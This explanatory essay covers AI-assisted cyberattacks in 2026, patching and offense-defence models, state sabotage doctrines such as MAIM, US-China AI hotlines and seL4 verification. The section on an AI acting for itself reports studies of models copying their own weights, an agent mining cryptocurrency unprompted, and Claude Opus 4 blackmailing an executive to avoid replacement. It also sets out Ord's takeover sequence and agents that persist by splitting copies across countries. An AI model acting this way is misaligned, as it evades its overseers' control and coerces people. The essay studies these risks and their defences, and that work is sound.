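In early November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents over the coming months. Software makers were finding and fixing flaws faster than ever, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that most servers use, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

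Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two statements can be reconciled because the attackers weren't using the newly found flaws. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's view that none of the weaknesses was new. Attackers combined free tools, originally made for security testers, with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to closed ones. One such tool was reportedly used in an intrusion at the European Commission in October.

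Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than seven. Investigators think many of the breaches involved AI. Organisations noticing or reporting more breaches could explain some of the eightfold increase, but probably not most of it.

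An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found with the help of OpenAI and Google models, The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). Word of the flaws had leaked early, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) says the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation.

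On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (2026).

### Why mass damage had not followed

Most of the attackers wanted money or information, and easier intrusions gave them no new reason to destroy computers. AI helps anyone who already wants destruction, but by December no such person was known to have used it to cause mass damage.

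The methods were also fairly easy to stop. The NCSC said that standard precautions would have prevented nearly everything it had seen, and that the tools were "noisy", meaning defenders could easily detect them. It warned that future tools might be quieter. Peterson and colleagues had thought that standard practices could not work, and had expected people to respond to a major breach by putting more effort into them. Against the attackers of autumn 2026, those practices mostly worked for organisations that followed them. The Zero Energy test suggests they may not be enough against the best models, at least if nobody is watching the network. The NCSC responded to that test with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which said that progress in AI had changed the risk for every organisation.

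Few attackers had the best models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards, in the operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. People also still chose the targets and decided how to use what they found, which limited how many victims they could handle.

Some of these limits may not last. Cheap models are improving, and AI may soon need less supervision. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 experts about the following five years. On average, the experts gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from people using AI for weapons and cyberattacks, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. The survey counted $100 billion in losses, about ten times the damage from NotPetya, as a catastrophe, and it grouped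 biological weapons with cyberattacks, so the figure isn't an estimate of the chance that hackers will kill a million people.

### The patching race

When a software maker publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. People used to need days or weeks to do this and write an exploit. The open model GLM 5.3 has done both for Firefox before users received the update.

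Suppose a million servers have the same flaw. The maker publishes a fix on day 0, and every ten days the owners install it on half the servers that still need it.

servers still open = 1,000,000 × ½^(days ÷ 10)

About 812,000 servers are still vulnerable on day 3, six and a half times the 125,000 still vulnerable on day 30, so attackers can target more servers with the same exploit if they have it ready sooner.

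| How fast owners install the fix | Open on day 30 | Open on day 3 | Open on day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half every ten days | 125,000 | 812,000 | 933,000 |
| Half every five days | 16,000 | 660,000 | 871,000 |
| Half every day | almost none | 125,000 | 500,000 |

If attackers produce exploits ten times faster, owners have to patch ten times faster to keep the number of exposed servers from rising. Patching twice as fast helps a great deal against an exploit that arrives 30 days after the patch is released, but only a little against one that arrives after 3 days. A zero-day is exploited before a patch exists, so all million servers are open to it.

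The formula also assumes that owners eventually fix everything. If one server in ten is never fixed, 100,000 stay vulnerable however long the attacker takes. Many computers in factories and hospitals are never fixed, because stopping them for an update is expensive or the manufacturer has gone out of business.

An unpatched server won't necessarily be broken into. If owners of PHP servers had installed the fix at the slowest rate in the table, about 70% of the servers would still have been unpatched on 26 October, and no mass exploitation had been reported by then. Some sites had limited access in the meantime, which is useful when an owner can't install a fix at once.

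Automatic updates speed up installation, but they carry risks. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. An intruder who controls the update system can also reach every customer at once, as in the SolarWinds case. Software makers can reduce both dangers by sending an update to a small share of machines first and checking for problems, but the other machines stay vulnerable in the meantime.

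### Does attack or defence gain more?

Attackers and defenders can both use AI to look for software flaws. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that when both sides put more effort into a contest, the attacker may benefit at first and the defender later. When both sides search only a little, they find different flaws, so attackers find many that the defenders have missed. If both search enough, they find nearly all the flaws, and the defenders can fix the ones attackers would have used.

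An invented example shows how this works. A program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds the same share of them, p. If the defenders' fixes reach a share f of the computers, an attacker who picks a computer at random can use, on average:

usable flaws = 100 × p × (1 − f × p)

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if fixes reach every computer | Usable flaws if fixes reach half |
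|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 38 |
| 90% | 9 | 50 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

In the example, better AI eventually helps the defenders if fixes reach every computer, as Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested, but attackers keep gaining as AI improves if fixes reach only half. How well AI finds flaws may therefore matter less than how many fixes people write and install. The example leaves out the new flaws that new software can bring, and AI now writes a great deal of new software. It also treats all flaws alike, although one serious flaw may be enough for an intruder.

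AI can also write fixes. In August 2025 DARPA, which had run the 2016 contest between hacking machines, held the final of another. Seven teams' AI systems searched 54 million lines of code. They found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted, and fixed 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws. In October 2025 Google DeepMind said that its CodeMender system had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, and that researchers had reviewed each one before submitting it.

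Glasswing was much less successful at getting flaws fixed. Five months in, VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, counted only 202 findings as fixed, or 0.8% of the total. Fewer than one in ten had reached the software's maintainers. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave an earlier count of 97 fixed out of 1,596 that Anthropic had disclosed to maintainers. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic withheld the details outsiders would need to check its figures.

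Mozilla and the Linux developers, by contrast, fixed hundreds of flaws in weeks. They have staff or many contributors, while some other open-source projects depend on a few volunteers. Those volunteers must check whether each report is real and whether a proposed fix breaks something else. Paying them, or lending them engineers, would probably improve security more than finding another 10,000 flaws.

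Martin reports that David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects attackers to gain more in the short term because autonomous defences aren't reliable enough yet. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) adds that defenders can't use AI the way attackers do. One likely reason is that mistakes do defenders more harm. If an attack fails, the attacker's AI can try another target, but a hospital whose AI wrongly shuts down its records system harms its own patients.

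Defenders have the advantage of being able to search their own systems openly, with the source code and passwords in hand, and repeat the search after every change. In a two-week trial, AISI used AI models to look for mistakes in the set-up of its own cloud systems, and found and fixed several real ones. Even so, attackers probably have the overall advantage in the short term, as Chismon expects, and how long they keep it depends mostly on whether organisations can fix weaknesses faster.

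### Keeping the ability from attackers

Glasswing gave defenders a powerful model before others could use it, an approach that IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls differential access. The head start lasts until attackers steal the model or another developer releases one that is equally good.

Glasswing's partners may not keep their head start for long. On The Last Ones, open-weight models were about seven months behind the best closed models, according to The Decoder. The cheapest open model also cost far less to run, at $1.19 for a full-length test compared with about $85 for one of Anthropic's models. If seven months is a fair guide, the partners had until roughly November 2026 to use their head start, and after five months they had fixed very little of what they had found.

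Restricting Mythos Preview probably delayed some attackers, because writing exploits was the skill in which it had improved most, and open models don't catch up equally in every skill. NIST tested Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot, on 41 tasks that involved writing exploits. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the strongest models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) therefore goes too far in claiming that the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had already given up on keeping AI hacking abilities from malicious users.

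Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026 and whose weights it published in November. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Kimi K3 had scored 33%, so removing the material took away only about a sixth of the improvement.

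Removing hacking knowledge is attractive for open models because users can't switch the removal off as they can a safety filter, but they can train the model on attack material themselves. Removal also seems to work less well for hacking than it might for narrower subjects, because a model that understands programs deeply can work out much of what it was never shown. It also hinders defenders, who need the same knowledge to test their own systems.

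### If an AI acted for itself

In all these attacks, people chose the targets. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, describes how an AI whose aims conflicted with people's might gain power through intrusions of its own. It would hide copies of itself on insecure computers, take over many more, and use them to get money and influence over people. Ord points out that human criminals have already done each of these things. He admits that the last stage, in which the AI uses these gains to overpower humanity, is more speculative.

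Researchers have tested parts of this sequence.

1. Hidden copies: AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) found that models could copy weights out of simply protected systems and start up rented computers. They struggled to pass identity checks and to keep copies running for long. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), researchers at Apollo Research told models to pursue a goal and let them discover a plan to replace them. In some trials, models tried to copy what they took to be their own weights to another server.
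2. Many machines: models have captured whole simulated networks when told to. They haven't been seen assembling millions of real machines for their own use.
3. Money: Anthropic built a test from 405 programs that held cryptocurrency and that thieves had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Mythos Preview exploited every flaw it was tested on, Epoch AI notes, but the money was simulated. In *Let It Flow* (2025), researchers linked to Alibaba reported that an AI agent had begun mining cryptocurrency on their chips during training, although nobody had told it to.
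4. Influence over people: in a 2025 experiment, Anthropic put models in charge of a fictional company's email and let them learn both that an executive planned to replace them and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of the trials.

There is stronger evidence about what models can do than about what they would choose to do. In Zero Energy and the cryptocurrency test, people gave the orders. Most of the experiments in which models acted against their owners were contrived, with a threat to the model and an easy way for it to respond. The Alibaba case is stronger evidence because nobody staged it, but the behavior may have been an accident of trial-and-error training rather than something the model planned. No model is publicly known to have carried out the whole sequence, even in a test.

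Ord's first step is also harder for a leading model than it sounds, because each working copy needs many chips. A million hijacked home computers linked over the internet would run such a model more slowly than a data centre would. A smaller model could spread more easily but would be less capable.

Defenders therefore have the best chance of stopping such an AI during the early steps. Limits on outgoing data make it harder to copy the weights out, and companies that rent out chips can check who is paying and what is running. If copies had already spread, defenders would have to find all of them, because any copy they missed could start again once it had enough chips.

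## 2025–2026: Sabotage between states and the risk of war

If an AI broke into a military network by itself during a crisis, the officers who found it might assume that a rival state had sent it. They could make the same mistake about an intrusion by a criminal or a teenager. If their country then retaliated against the rival state, it could start a war.

### How governments could misread an intrusion

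In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders got into Defense Department computers. Officials suspected Iraq, but investigators traced the intrusions to two Californian teenagers and an Israeli who had coached them. Some intruders encourage such mistakes, as Russian military intelligence did when it attacked the computers of the 2018 Winter Olympics with a program containing false clues that pointed to North Korea. Investigators solved both cases, but a government that expects an attack within hours can't wait weeks for an answer.

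Even when a government knows who the intruder is, it may not know what the intruder wants. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), the political scientist Ben Buchanan pointed out that states break into rivals' networks partly for defence, to learn what the rivals are planning. But an intruder who can copy files can usually delete them too, so the victim has reason to fear sabotage. In 2024 American agencies said that a Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years. They judged that it was preparing for sabotage in a crisis, because its targets made little sense for ordinary spying. China denied involvement. The agencies' reasoning is fairly convincing when the target is a water company, but it wouldn't apply to a military headquarters, which is worth both spying on and sabotaging.

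Mistakes about nuclear systems would be the most dangerous. James Acton, a physicist who studies nuclear policy, noted in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) that some satellites and communication links serve both nuclear and conventional forces. A state might break into them to gain an advantage in a conventional war, and its rival might mistake this for preparations to disable the rival's nuclear weapons.

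An intruder could also create a false alarm. In November 1979 American warning computers showed a large Soviet missile attack because training data had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars, found no missiles and cancelled the alert. Someone who broke into such computers could enter similar data on purpose. Officers could still detect the false alarm by checking separate sensors, unless the intruder had reached those too, but they would have little time because a long-range missile takes only about half an hour to arrive.

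Secret access to a rival's nuclear command could make a crisis harder to resolve even if the intruder never used it. Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay explained why in *Thermonuclear cyberwar* (2017). A state that can disable its rival's missiles can't say so, because the rival would find the flaw and fix it. The rival therefore still believes its missiles work, while the intruder believes they don't, so both refuse to back down.

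Automated replies would leave even less time to correct a mistake. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell about 9% and mostly recovered within the hour, as trading programs reacted to one another. Exchanges can halt trading when prices move too fast, but nobody would have the authority to stop both countries' automated defences if they began reacting to each other in the same way.

### When striking first seems cheaper

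Peterson and colleagues expected finished nanotechnology designs to create a Hobbesian trap, in which fear alone tempts each side to strike first. They saw "no simple answer" to this problem.

Suppose a government thinks that striking first would cause it 30 units of harm and that being struck first would cause it 100. If it puts the chance of an attack at p, the expected harm from waiting is 100 × p, so striking first has the lower expected harm once p passes 30%. If being struck first would cause 1,000 units of harm, the threshold falls to 3%.

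Suppose the government then finds an intruder in its warning system, and its estimate of p rises from 2% to 4%. It now has a reason to strike if its threshold is 3%, but not if it is 30%. Its rival can do the same calculation and now has more to fear, so the rival has a reason to strike even sooner.

This simple version assumes that a first strike always works. If a strike fails, and the attacker then suffers the full blow it was trying to prevent, the sum becomes:

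chance of attack above which striking pays = 30 ÷ cost of being struck first + chance that the strike fails

| Cost of being struck first | Strike always works | Strike fails 1 time in 10 | Strike fails half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 40% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 13% | 53% |

Nuclear-armed submarines discourage a first strike mainly by making it likely to fail, since an attacker can't be confident of finding all of them. Access to a rival's nuclear command could encourage a first strike, because a government that believed, rightly or wrongly, that it could block every launch order would think the strike almost certain to succeed.

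The model also leaves out a government's options other than striking or waiting, such as talking to the rival or moving its own forces out of danger. It treats the harm from each choice as known, though leaders would be guessing, and it doesn't account for any reluctance to kill people who may never have planned an attack. When the United States had a large nuclear lead over the Soviet Union in the early 1950s, some Americans argued for a preventive war, but their government decided against it.

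### Gubrud's case about self-copying factories

In 1997 Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, argued that molecular manufacturing would make this kind of fear much worse. *Nanotechnology and International Security* assumes that factories might copy themselves in as little as 15 minutes. In perhaps a day, a country could then build as many weapons as its raw materials allowed. A rival that started 15 minutes late would have half as many factories, and one that started an hour late would be outnumbered 16 to 1. Gubrud thought that an advantage of only a few to one might make a surprise attack safe for the attacker.

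On these figures, an intruder would only need to stop the rival's factories for an hour, without touching any weapons, as long as the attack came before the rival caught up. Because the lead would disappear once both sides had used up their materials, the country that was ahead would also have a reason to hurry.

Gubrud expected the danger to continue after that. Both sides would have huge numbers of small weapons in the oceans and the space near Earth, close enough to hit each other almost at once. Even a force programmed to counterattack automatically couldn't send orders faster than light, so an attacker who struck everywhere at the same moment would have an advantage. The more weapons there were, the closer together they would be and the less warning either side would get.

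Spying would become harder to tolerate too. A country might send insect-sized devices to watch a rival's missile bases, and the same devices might be able to disable the missiles. If the rival was behind in technology, finding the devices could be its last warning before an attack. Buchanan later described the same problem with software.

Gubrud doubted that any country would get a decisive lead, but thought fear of one would be enough to start an arms race. He wanted countries to agree on limits and inspections while they were at peace, to ban weapons in orbit and eventually to form a single international security system. The 15-minute figure is for machinery that nobody has built, so his timetable is very uncertain. But he also argued that factories run entirely by AI could cause a similar race without molecular machinery, though they would copy themselves more slowly. In 2026, such factories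 are closer to being built than the nanofactory is.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposed using the fear of sabotage to prevent a race for AI dominance. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that any great power would try to sabotage a rival's AI project before it produced a system that could dominate everyone else. They called the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

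The plan proposed by Hendrycks and his co-writers is mainly meant to deter what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their successors with almost no human involvement. A state would begin with covert sabotage, such as spoiling a rival's training run. If that failed, it would move on to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally threats against things unrelated to AI. The rival could back down at any step. Countries would also build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and let one another inspect them.

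Some critics, including Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, question the premise that either the United States or China could get a decisive lead, since the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into a very large one. Governments might act on that possibility even if it were unlikely.

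Sabotage also might not stop anyone. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that wants to prevent the development of smarter-than-human AI, points out that developers can restart from the last good copy of a model. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the work but never halted it. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with Iran's continued uranium enrichment at Natanz after Stuxnet.

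In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise the related problem that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it may as well keep going. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could still help, because the country would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and ignoring repeated warnings would make its intentions clear. Their reply is a reasonable argument for using sabotage to slow a race, but a weaker one for using it as a deterrent.

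States would also have to know when to act. AI takes over research gradually, so there may be no obvious moment when a rival crosses the line. David Abecassis, another critic, thought the final stage might last only days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give it months or years. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than the plan assumes. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any AI race dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that a line need not be exact. They note that American generals have indicated they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be. No such attack has taken down the American grid, they add, but this is weak evidence that an inexact line deters, since nobody knows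 whether a rival wanted to try.

The plan also conflicts with good computer security. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), AI projects would need enough security to keep out criminals and terrorists, but not so much that rival states couldn't watch and sabotage them. RAND's third security level roughly fits that description, and the reviews reported in December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at about that level. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if the companies became much harder to break into, states could threaten only missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise against protecting projects in ways that a rival might see as a drastic escalation. But leaving leading models within reach of foreign spies is a serious risk to take for a threat that may not work, because a state that can sabotage a model can probably steal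 it as well.

Some RAND researchers would prefer to make attacks less rewarding. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the AI industry resilient enough to deter conflict. In the first-strike calculation, resilience reduces the loss from being struck first. If that loss falls from 100 to 40, a strike that itself brings a loss of 30 is worthwhile only when the chance of being attacked is above 75%, even if the strike always works. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with restraint on both sides and assurances that neither will use AI to overpower the other. A country can start building resilience without anyone else's agreement, though spare data centres are expensive.

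### Military AI cyber agents

States may use AI to carry out sabotage. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) examines systems that would plan and conduct attacks with no person involved. Dubber and Lazar knew of no public evidence that anyone had used one. They thought AI tools could already do nearly every stage of an attack, but were weakest at deciding what to do once inside a network. The Zero Energy results of December 2026 suggest that AI has since improved a good deal at this.

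Dubber and Lazar give two reasons why states would build such agents. The first is to put pressure on a rival by threatening its electricity, fuel and water. The second is to have what they call a "cyber dead hand", a system that would retaliate automatically if an enemy killed a country's leaders or cut the country off from the internet. This might appeal to smaller states that can't afford nuclear weapons. Dubber and Lazar expect competition to make states use these agents before testing them properly.

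A dead hand that reacts to lost connections could mistake a damaged undersea cable for an attack. It would also deter only enemies who knew about it, but describing it in enough detail to convince them might help them disable it.

The larger worry is that the agent's owners could lose control of it. Unlike a rogue drone, which eventually runs out of fuel or ammunition, software can keep going. Dubber and Lazar describe an agent that splits its model into pieces and stores several copies of each piece on computers in different countries, so that it could survive losing many of those computers. They accept that slow connections would make it less capable, but expect engineers to overcome this within a few years. They also note that WannaCry and NotPetya, which could not adapt, together did more than $14 billion of damage.

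Their proposals fall into three groups:

- Limiting the spread of such agents. Governments shouldn't give them to proxy groups, and researchers should consider the risks before publishing models that can carry out whole attacks.
- Finding ways to detect and disable them, including software that notices unusual behaviour on infrastructure networks, decoy computers, and corrupted data that would make an agent malfunction.
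- Keeping essential services running without computers, by means of separate networks, manual controls and paper records.

The third group is the safest investment because it also helps against ordinary criminals. Corrupted data is riskier because an agent that behaves erratically inside a power station might do more harm than one that works as its makers intended.

Dubber and Lazar don't expect a ban to be enough. To prove compliance, a state would have to reveal its exploits, which would make them useless. A stolen or leaked agent could also reach people who had never agreed to the ban. Dubber and Lazar fear that a ban would make defenders complacent, though governments could presumably sign one and pay for defences too.

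### Why intrusions have seldom led to war

States have been breaking into one another's computers for decades, and no intrusion has clearly started a war. In *The dynamics of cyber conflict between rival antagonists, 2001–11*, Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness (2014) found cyber conflict between only 20 of the 126 pairs of rival states they studied, and most of it was mild. Governments have usually responded with sanctions, criminal charges or intrusions of their own. After an Iranian attack on its government computers in 2022, Albania considered asking its NATO allies to treat it as an attack on all of them, but broke off diplomatic relations with Iran instead.

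Governments sometimes use intrusions to avoid fighting. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off air strikes at the last minute, and the American military attacked Iranian computers instead.

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider (2019) found in *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains* that Americans were less willing to support military retaliation for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with comparable effects. However, survey answers are only a rough guide to what leaders would do in a crisis.

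War games come somewhat closer to a real crisis. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes one with 580 players. Some teams had a way into the enemy's nuclear command system, and some knew that their own might be vulnerable. The greater danger came from players who were overconfident about their access and attacked the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively. Fear of being vulnerable did not make players rush to use nuclear weapons, but vulnerability did encourage some to automate launches or let junior commanders order them. The first-strike table would predict the effect of overconfidence, since players who expect a strike to work need less fear to justify it.

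Two apparent exceptions came after fighting had begun, so we can learn little from them about whether an intrusion could start a war. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas hackers were using, but the two sides were already exchanging fire. The suspected Iranian attack on a British power plant in July 2026 came after the United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran.

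The record of past intrusions is good evidence that ordinary spying and disruption rarely lead to fighting, but much weaker evidence about worse attacks. Most of those intrusions killed few people or none and left damage that the victims could repair, which made restraint easier. Attackers may also have kept their operations mild because they feared the response to anything stronger.

AI could remove some of these reasons for restraint. One operator can now use AI to run dozens of intrusions at once, and a government that finds them all in the same week may think a war has begun. If governments let AI advise on the reply, it may be less cautious than human players. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) put five language models in charge of simulated countries. All five sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict,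 and in rare cases models chose to use nuclear weapons. Those models are now old, and they did not control real weapons.

Nobody has attacked a country with replicators, machines that copy themselves, so the record is almost no guide to how a government would respond. A government that saw their number doubling every day would have a strong reason to destroy the source at once, perhaps before it knew who was responsible.

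### Hotlines and agreements

In September 2026 the United States and China took a first step towards dealing with such mistakes. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed the system to Chinese officials in New York and left chip export controls out of the discussion. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue. By the end of President Xi's visit to Washington that week, they had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to talk again in November (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026).

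*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum may prove more useful than the agreement on AI if officers find an intruder in a military network, because they won't know at first whether AI was involved.

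EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported that Bessent described the channel on 10 November as a way to give rapid warnings about serious incidents. A week later, public statements still didn't specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

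If an AI agent escaped from an American company and got into a Chinese military network, the United States could use the channel to explain what had happened before China drew its own conclusions. But an attacker could give the same explanation to hide a deliberate intrusion, so China would want proof, such as technical details that helped it find and remove the agent. The company might not want to share them. An intruder could also forge or block messages, so the channel would need its own equipment and a reliable way to confirm who sent each message.

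Earlier hotlines have a mixed record. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to extend their nuclear risk link to computer incidents, and in 2016 the Obama administration used it to warn Russia about interfering in the American election. Russia received the warning, but it is unclear whether it changed anything. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from the American defence secretary. Deciding in advance who has to answer, and how quickly, would make the new channel more useful.

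Other promises concern the decision to use force. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). Such a promise would be hard for outsiders to check, and an officer with two minutes to approve a program's advice may add little judgement.

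States could also promise to stay out of one another's nuclear command and warning systems. Nobody could fully verify that they kept the promise, but each state would have its own reason to keep it, since a rival that found an intrusion might take it for the start of an attack. States could lower the risk further by giving nuclear forces their own satellites and communication links, so that an intruder looking for ordinary military secrets would have no reason to break into the nuclear systems. That would cost billions of dollars and take years.

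## 2009–2026: Software proved free of whole classes of flaw

A state can't be sure that a rival will keep a promise to stay out of its warning system, so it would be safer with a system that intruders can't enter. Peterson and colleagues thought engineers could build such systems. They wrote that most of the techniques had existed since the 1960s and 1970s and that the hard part was getting people to use them. Their best example was seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers completed a mathematical proof of its code in 2009.

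### What a proof adds to testing

Formal verification uses a machine-checked mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification, a precise description of what the program should do. The proof covers every possible input, including those that tests don't try. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and a computer testing a billion of them a second would need 585 years to finish.

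But a proof can rest on a false assumption about the machine the program runs on. In the 1980s the computer scientist Jon Bentley published a proof of binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle. To find the middle, the program adds the positions of the two ends and halves the sum. In 2006 Joshua Bloch, then at Google, pointed out that this fails on very long lists. If the ends are at positions 1.2 billion and 1.4 billion, the sum is 2.6 billion, but an ordinary 32-bit number can't go above about 2.1 billion. The sum wraps round to a negative number, and after halving it the program looks for an item at position −847,483,648. Bentley had done the proof by hand and treated numbers as unlimited in size. A proof checker that accounted for how the computer stores numbers would have rejected the proof.

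### What the seL4 proof covers

seL4 is a microkernel, the part of an operating system that must have full control of the computer. It shares out memory and decides which programs can communicate. Everything else, including the software that runs printers and network cards, works outside it with less power.

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the kernel has about 10,000 lines of code and its proof about 480,000. The developers spent two person-years designing and writing the kernel, 11 proving it correct and nine more improving their methods and tools. Testing had found 16 defects in the code, and the proof then exposed another 144.

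The main proof shows that the code always does what the specification describes, which rules out whole classes of common error, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. Further proofs show that a correctly configured kernel stops programs from changing data, reading secrets or interfering with one another without permission. On some processors the proof extends to the machine code, so users don't have to trust the compiler that translated it from source code. The seL4 project warns that not every property has been proved for every platform.

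The developers also publish what they take for granted. The main assumptions in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* are:

- About 340 lines of hand-written low-level code on Arm processors are correct, as are about 1,200 lines that start the kernel.
- The hardware works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- Devices that can write directly to memory, as many network cards can, don't overwrite the kernel.
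- Programs don't learn secrets by measuring how long operations take. The proof of secrecy leaves out such timing leaks.

Work on some of the gaps continues. The *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* describe progress towards a proof about timing leaks and an early idea for proving a version of seL4 that runs programs across many processor cores.

### DARPA's attempts to break in

Between 2012 and 2017 DARPA ran a programme called HACMS, in which researchers rebuilt the software of drones and other vehicles using formal methods. A red team of professional testers then tried to break in remotely. Fisher and colleagues report that the testers had the full source code and design documents, but weren't allowed to touch the vehicles or attack the hardware.

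Before the rebuilding, the testers had six weeks with the original vehicles and found serious vulnerabilities in all of them. They connected to a small quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves.

The researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in a language that prevents memory errors. They proved that the software would drop any message that was malformed or came from someone without the right credentials. The testers had another six weeks and couldn't get in.

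In the next phase the researchers added seL4, which divided the quadcopter's mission computer into two compartments, one for the critical software and one for Linux and an ordinary camera program. They set up an unmanned Boeing helicopter in a similar way. This time the testers also received full control of the Linux compartment, as if they had already broken in. The testers destroyed the camera program while the quadcopter was flying, but in six weeks they did not get out of the compartment or disturb the flight.

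In the last phase, the researchers added a proved program that kept the helicopter inside a set area. Malware loaded by a disloyal mechanic or hidden in a new camera could not make the helicopter leave.

Gernot Heiser (2021), whose group worked on seL4, reported that hackers at that year's DEF CON conference also failed against the quadcopter. Peterson and colleagues' claim that no other software had withstood a red-team attack of this kind seems too strong, because the same testers had already failed against the first rebuilt quadcopter, which didn't yet use seL4. But letting the attackers start inside the computer was a much harder test than most software faces, and the result is good evidence that the compartments worked. It is weak evidence of protection against radio jamming or stolen credentials, and the attackers were people, not the AI systems of 2026.

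### Does a cleverer attacker do better?

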